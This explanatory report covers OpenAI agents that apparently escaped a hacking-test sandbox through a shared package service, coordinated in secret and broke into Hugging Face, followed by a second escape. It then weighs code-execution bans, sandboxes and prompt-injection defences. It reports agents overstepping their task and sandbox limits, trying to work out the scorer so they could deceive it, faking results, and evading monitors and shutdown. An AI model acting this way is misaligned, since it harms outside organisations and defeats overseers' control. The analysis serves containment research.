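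Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and read records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. There was so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, so most claims about what would have stopped the attack come from OpenAI alone.

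### The test and its sandbox

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of known software flaws that Anthropic also used to test Opus 5. Each agent worked in a container that offered, depending on the task, a shell, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. When an agent needed a package, an internal service fetched it from the public internet. All the agents shared this service, so a flaw in it could affect every sandbox.

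About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It also turned off the filters that screen customers' cyber requests because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability.

### Warning signs in May and June

The trouble began on 8 May, when an agent in training was given an office task rather than a hacking test. It had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but couldn't open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried, unsuccessfully, to reach the internet through the package service.

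Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file tried to ask other agents for it. By 26 May, agents had an unsanctioned way to exchange messages and a working route to the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around then, but the people who handled the next security incident did not know how significant the activity was.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the package service. A security tool flagged unusual network activity the next day, and staff traced it to the test. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents then used the service so heavily that it failed on 4 July, and OpenAI discovered the break-in only while repairing the service.

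OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

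### The attack

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the internet and set up a new way to exchange messages |
| 9 | Agents take over a customer's test application on the cloud service Modal, which later serves as a base |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and shares them |
| 11 | Agents obtain secrets from Hugging Face's servers, then run their own commands there |
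| 12 | Agents gain administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines |
| 13 | Agents copy private source code, and Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

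OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 of them communicated with one another and about 700 took part in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They started with control of one server and gained administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

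OpenAI took much longer to notice. Activity against its own systems triggered its alert 11 days after the agents reached the internet and six days after Hugging Face had shut them out. OpenAI took its first steps to stop the test about five and a half hours after the alert, and during that time agents gained administrator access to a group of its machines.

### Which barrier failed

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that held their test sandboxes. One of them tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network rules blocked it. It then got out through the package service, which other agents had used to reach the internet the day before.

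The rule therefore blocked direct connections but left an indirect route open. Claude Cowork's proxy had a similar weakness, but there the attacker needed only an ordinary upload function. OpenAI's agents had to find and exploit flaws that the service's developer didn't know about, which takes much more skill.

Other steps were much simpler. The agents got into Hugging Face accounts with credentials that people had accidentally published. In May, they had exchanged messages using access that OpenAI had given them. Better software security would not have prevented either.

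The incident doesn't fit neatly into any of the three risks of self-exfiltration, unauthorized replication and cyber misuse. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI's report mentions no attempt to copy a model's weights. But the agents took over other organisations' machines and kept control of them for a time, which a model would also need to do to run copies of itself without paying for computers.

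### Why so many agents joined in

Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't solve. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%). These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were more likely to join the discussion when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

OpenAI thinks the agents were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, so they could deceive it about how they got their answers. The attack did not improve the agents' scores.

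Some agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One hesitated for this reason, then carried on when another agent told it to. A few refused to take part. But among 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to a general inclination to help other agents.

Training had probably encouraged some of this behaviour. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks as the run went on. Training sometimes rewarded this probing because the agents completed the task. A developer can reduce this incentive by repairing impossible tasks and rewarding agents that report them, without restricting what the agents can do with code.

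### Would a restriction on coding have prevented it?

Nobody has repeated the incident with different restrictions, so the answers here are inferences, apart from a few tests that OpenAI ran afterwards.

A model with no coding ability could hardly have carried out the attack. But it would also have failed every task in ExploitGym, so there would have been no reason to test it. Withholding cyber training, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, would have been a milder training-level restriction. That might have made the unknown flaws in the package service harder to exploit. It would have helped less once any agent had succeeded, because agents shared what they found. For example, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced an exploit that another agent had developed.

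Request-level filters would probably have blocked much of the attack. OpenAI found that its production filters would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, and Wijk and colleagues think such filters would have stopped many of the agents' actions. However, the filters would also have blocked the test itself, because ExploitGym tasks require writing exploits, so a developer can't measure a model's full hacking ability with them on.

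Some of OpenAI's other production safeguards are easier to combine with such a test. In early experiments after the incident, models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and agent software that OpenAI gives customers. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI checked.

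OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this is weak evidence of how well they would detect an attack nobody has studied yet.

A tool-level restriction would probably have prevented the first warning sign. An agent could do a spreadsheet task using only functions that read cells, enter values and insert formulas, which would have given it no general way to probe the package service. This restriction wouldn't work for ExploitGym, where an agent needs a shell to write and run exploits.

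Limited functions also protect a system only if the agent can't get around them. In another training task, an agent had to make a post on a simulated social media site show a particular time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent explored its machine, gained full control of it and changed the time. OpenAI's training rewarded this as a success.

The sandbox was an environment-level restriction that failed, but a stricter version could have closed the route the agents used. OpenAI could have copied approved packages into each sandbox beforehand and left out the shared service. The agents then couldn't have used the service to reach the internet or contact one another, but they also couldn't have installed a package that nobody had expected them to need. OpenAI made a similar choice after the incident, when it cut the research sandboxes off from the service and then removed the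 service from that environment.

A stricter sandbox therefore seems the best of the four options for a hacking test, because the agent can still do the work the test measures, though fixed functions might have been enough for a spreadsheet task.

### A "losing battle"?

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra calls focusing only on secure test environments a "losing battle". Cotra argues that a developer can strengthen its sandboxes, but within six months its agents will be much more capable, and if they still have the same motivations, they will search just as hard for a way out. Cotra wants AI companies, researchers and governments to find ways to stop models from being motivated to cheat, and to agree on minimum standards for every developer.

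In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. If later agents are better at hiding what they do, developers may not get another incident this easy to study.

OpenAI's plan, published a few days before the Axios article, offers a partial answer. It assumes that agents will sometimes break through a barrier, so containment shouldn't depend on any single one. High-risk code has to run in a virtual machine. The sandbox and the larger group of machines around it have independent network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that sandboxes can reach.

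Independent layers help most if each agent has to get through all of them alone. In a hypothetical case with two layers, each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way through any given layer, and each attempt is independent of the others.

| | Chance that at least one agent gets out |
|---|---|
| One layer | 70% |
| Two layers, agents work alone | 0.12% |
| Two layers, agents share what they find | 49% |

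When the agents work alone, one of them has to solve both layers itself, but when they share solutions, one agent can solve the first layer and another the second, and then all 1,200 can get through both. In this example, keeping the agents from communicating matters far more than adding a second layer. That fits the July attack, in which the agents specialised and built on one another's discoveries.

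OpenAI and Cotra agree on more than the phrase "losing battle" suggests. OpenAI also plans to train its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. They differ mainly in emphasis. Cotra thinks barriers will fall further behind unless models' motivations change, while OpenAI is working hard to improve both.

### The second escape

Another agent got out of its sandbox less than a month after OpenAI published its plan. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). As in the May spreadsheet task, the agent was not taking a hacking test. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that OpenAI's security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack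 were insufficient.

Monitoring had become much faster, though. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, compared with 11 days in July. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the shutdown failure. Monitoring worked but two other layers failed, so the incident supports both OpenAI's case for having several layers and Cotra's doubts about relying on them.

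OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed the gap was closed and tested its defences further, according to IANS. It was broader than the August pause, which covered only some reinforcement learning.

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It was also resuming frontier training behind new barriers, and had used its strongest models to look for ways through them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Developers should therefore not assume that even a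 virtual machine will contain the strongest models. It is better for developers to find these openings through testing than for an agent to find them during training, but testing cannot show that none remain.

OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself fails. This could have saved most of the two and a half hours in September, but it would not have helped in June, when staff investigated an alert and decided to let the test continue.

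### Similar incidents

OpenAI saw the same persistence in another model during a test unrelated to hacking, in which the task was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

Other organisations have had incidents too. Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, an article about OpenAI's August pause, reports that Anthropic said Claude had hacked three companies, and that AISI found 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to carry out attacks. Several of Anthropic's incidents, like OpenAI's, happened during cyber tests without production filters.

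METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some involved agents faking results or acting against their users' intentions rather than escaping. The count doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out runs in which nothing went wrong. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

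## What does an agent lose when it cannot write or run code?

An agent that can't run code can't do the work people most often use agents for. Software engineering makes up nearly half of what agents do through Anthropic's API, and many analysts, scientists and office workers also rely on code that an agent writes. Other jobs, such as answering customers' questions about their orders, need only a few fixed functions. But an agent limited to those functions can still do harm, because sending an email or a payment takes no programming.

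### How much agent work is software work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of about a million tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most.

The sample counts tool calls, not jobs, which exaggerates the share of software work because one programming job can involve many file edits. Suppose a software job takes 100 calls and any other job takes ten. If each kind of work accounts for half the calls, there are ten other jobs for every software job, so software makes up about 9% of jobs.

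People who chat with a model ask for code less often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* puts coding at 35% of Claude use in February 2026. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), code and technical work made up about a sixth of what people got from chat and Cowork conversations. The two studies used different methods, so their figures can't be compared to measure a decline. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) does describe some coding continuing to move from chat to more automated work through the API.

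*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that software work is also the largest category in Codex. It sorted requests by what the user wanted, regardless of which tools the agent used. A request for a sales chart counts as data analysis even if the agent writes 200 lines of Python to draw it, so figures like these probably understate how much agents depend on code.

### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

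AI research is one of the areas where a developer would lose most. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that much of the work OpenAI's research agents do is coding, running evaluations, fixing infrastructure and monitoring experiments, while people decide what needs doing.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often these agents finish a task without human help. The table groups the tasks by how long a person would need to complete them.

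| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so it's unclear how much of the rise comes from better models. Success also varied widely by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. A developer could probably keep some of the monitoring by giving agents functions that only read logs and raise alerts, but no set of fixed functions would let an agent write new software.

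OpenAI's researchers value their agents. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would hypothetically trade to keep the best coding agents, and the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers still complained about the agents' poor research judgment and "AI slop".

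### Why other jobs need code

A model that reads a spreadsheet of 50,000 payments as text may exceed its context window or make arithmetic mistakes. A short program adds the payments exactly, and a person can run it again to check the result. Code is useful in any job with too much data to read or a calculation that has to be right.

Scientists use agents heavily for data analysis. Anthropic examined 207,049 research sessions and found that it made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

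Business staff need code too. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the work OpenAI's business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. Staff in non-technical jobs used it to automate tasks, convert data and fix errors. The Next Web reports that people who aren't developers make up 20% of Codex's 5 million weekly users, and that their numbers are growing three times as fast as engineers'.

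People like coding agents for more than their ability to code. In Anthropic's June data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so contained a single request from the user. These users seem to value handing over a whole job, which an agent without a shell could also let them do.

### The drawing that Opus 5 could not see

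When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it described a test task in which the model used code to replace a missing tool. Opus 5 had a drawing of a machine part and had to write code to rebuild the part as a 3D model in FreeCAD, a design program. The testers deliberately gave it no way to look at the drawing.

An image file stores the colour of each pixel as numbers, which a program can read. Opus 5 wrote a program that worked out the part's geometry from the pixels, then rebuilt the whole part. It succeeded repeatedly, while no competing model with the same setup solved the task in five attempts.

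This resourcefulness is useful to a customer, but it should worry a developer who wants to restrict an agent. The testers had removed the image viewer, but the agent could still get information from the image because it had the file and a way to run code. Similarly, if a developer removes an agent's web browser but leaves it Python and a network connection, the agent can fetch a web page with a few lines of code.

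Taking away code execution would have worked better. Opus 5 could still have written the image-reading program, but it could not have run it. It would then have failed the task, which required code. Opus 5 broke no rule, since the testers had made the task harder without forbidding a workaround.

### How an agent with fixed functions works

An agent with fixed functions runs in the same loop as any other agent, but its developer decides in advance what each function can do and which values it accepts. For the agent that reconciles invoices, one function might look up a payment and accept only an invoice number. The agent's software checks each function call the model generates and rejects it unless the function exists and the values are allowed.

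This check allows precise limits. If the agent can make payments, for example, the function could refuse any payment that is above €500 or goes to a supplier that isn't on the company's list. The limits should also cover totals, because an agent that wrongly made 400 payments of €500 would send out €200,000 without breaking either rule.

An agent that cannot write scripts needs many more steps for long jobs. Reading 400 invoices and looking up 400 payments takes 800 calls, which a single script could make. Models can also lose track of that many calls, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in the tests by Patel and colleagues. The developer could instead write a larger function that matches every invoice to a payment by number and amount and returns only the exceptions, but someone has to realise in advance that the agent will need it.

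In published comparisons, writing code helps agents mainly on long jobs, as the tests by Patel and colleagues showed. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* tested 17 models in 2024 and reported success rates up to 20% higher when models acted through Python. In both studies, the models' code mostly called functions that the researchers had supplied. The results therefore show that scripts are a good way to combine functions, but are weaker evidence about the value of an unrestricted shell.

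Tidy Design's *Help! My coding agent can run code*, a newsletter post about building agents, gives two reasons why a large set of narrow tools doesn't work for programming. First, agents tend to do worse with many tools than with a few, probably because their training data contains far more code than examples of choosing among special-purpose tools. Second, a coding agent is most useful when it can do things its developer never thought of. The post recommends narrow tools for other products, such as a customer support agent.

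The table is a rough guide to which jobs suit fixed functions.

| Job | Are fixed functions enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about orders | Yes | A few operations cover almost every case |
| Sending meeting reminders | Yes | The steps rarely change |
| Reconciling invoices | Mostly | A clerk can handle unusual layouts |
| Producing regular sales reports | Mostly | The developer can write a function for each report |
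| Analysing new scientific data | Rarely | A new question may need a new calculation |
| Writing or repairing software | No | The agent has to write code and test it |

A function also must not allow more than it appears to. Tidy Design gives the example of a function that runs code in R, a language for statistics. This function is just as dangerous as a shell, though it might seem safer, because an R program can run shell commands.

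Limiting access to data can help when a function is flexible. An agent with read-only access to a database can write any query without changing a record. Anthropic thinks companies can deploy such an agent far more widely than one that can change a live database.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing the action

Fixed functions don't stop an outsider from influencing which function the agent uses. A dishonest supplier could hide an instruction in an invoice to pay the bill twice, and the payment function would process both payments as usual.

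In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues propose a rule for such cases. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with serious consequences. Their designs include these three:

- The model chooses from a list of actions and never reads the results.
- The agent fixes its sequence of function calls before it reads anything untrusted.
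- One model uses the tools but never reads the untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools.

If the invoice agent committed to its tool calls before reading any invoices, it would plan to read each invoice, look up the payment and record the result. Text hidden in an invoice could not add a payment to that plan, but it could still give a false amount, so the agent might record the wrong result.

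In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe CaMeL, a system in which a model writes its plan for the user's request as a short program in a restricted form of Python before reading any untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before each function call. For example, it could block payment records from being sent to an address that came from an invoice.

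CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle untrusted text. A system without CaMeL's protection completed 84%, so the loss was modest. CaMeL also keeps much of the convenience of scripts without giving the agent a general way to run code.

One way to split the work between agents is to have one agent read untrusted text and pass only structured facts to the main agent. According to Anthropic, this gives an attacker a new way to mislead the main agent if it trusts those facts more than it would trust the original text.

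### Using a computer through its screen

An agent can also use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports recent scores on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark for this kind of computer use.

| Model | Score | Approximate time per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 75 minutes |

The times come from simulations. In July, before GPT-6 Astra came out, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 beat every other model on this benchmark at any given cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announces further improvements in computer use.

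Agents that can control a computer's screen are capable enough to undermine a ban on code. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can install and test software. An agent with a full desktop could download a ready-made program and run it, or open a terminal and type commands. If the developer removed the terminal, the agent might find a website that runs Python. A tool-level restriction therefore has to cover screen control too, for instance by allowing only a few applications and websites.

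Even without any of these routes, an agent could use a browser to rent a server or move money. But without a script, it would take far longer to check 400 invoices or repeat an attack many times.

### Harm that takes no code

Tidy Design ranks five mistakes an agent could make, from easiest to hardest to undo: deleting a file, deleting a database table, spending money, sending an email and revealing a secret. Backups help with the first two. An agent needs only ordinary functions to make the three that are hardest to undo.

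Anthropic's study of tool calls supports the same conclusion. Claude rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the ratings for groups of similar actions. The last column of the table is a judgment about the type of work and is not part of the study.

| What the agents did | Average risk | Is general code execution necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Hid code that steals access keys in ordinary-looking software | 6.0 | Usually |
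| Moved containers of sodium and reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | No |
| Retrieved patients' medical records | 4.4 | No |
| Responded to fire emergencies | 3.6 | No |
| Installed bug fixes on live websites | 3.6 | Usually |

Some of these actions may have been simulations, and Anthropic believes many of the thefts were tests. The riskiest group involved code, but a ban on running code would not make the laboratory and hospital agents less dangerous.

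Persuasion doesn't require code either. An agent that can send messages could ask an employee for a password or talk a clerk into approving a false invoice. Restricting whom the agent can contact would reduce this risk more than restricting its ability to code.

An agent that can write code but not run it can also give the program to a person. An attacker who wanted the program will run it, and an honest user might run it without understanding it. In the February exercise, Claude sent an employee's credentials to an outside address, and Anthropic observes that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

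Users may not have time to check their agents' output, either. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

Still, relying on a person to run its code slows the agent down. Difficult exploits and installations usually take many rounds of running a program, reading the error and trying again. If a person has to run every version, the agent can't make hundreds of attempts overnight, and the person has many chances to become suspicious.

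### Would companies accept the cost?

The obvious objection is that companies won't give up this much useful work, especially if their competitors keep it. Anthropic's choices support this. In May 2026 it wrote that its agents routinely had enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to allow a year earlier. It argued that as agents do more of the work of whole teams, companies lose so much by not using them that the case for adoption becomes much stronger than the case against, provided that developers can make the products safe.

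However, many deployments never need a general way to run code. About half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample were for work other than software engineering. Companies also already accept some limits, since 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Johnston and colleagues report that even in Codex, about 40% of turns used no outside tool.

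That reply may weaken as people give agents larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues estimate that in December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026 the share was 25.6%. Longer jobs are more likely to include a step that no developer prepared a function for.

The objection is convincing against taking coding ability away from every agent, or from a model that customers use for many purposes. It is much weaker against denying a shell to a customer support agent, which would lose little without one. Where an agent does need code, a sandbox usually sacrifices less usefulness than a ban, because it restricts what the code can reach but still allows useful work.

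A company can also change whether an agent can run code partway through a job. With Opus 5, Anthropic began testing a feature that lets developers change an agent's tools mid-conversation. The invoice agent could use fixed functions for ordinary invoices and get sandboxed Python only when a clerk approves it for an unusual batch.
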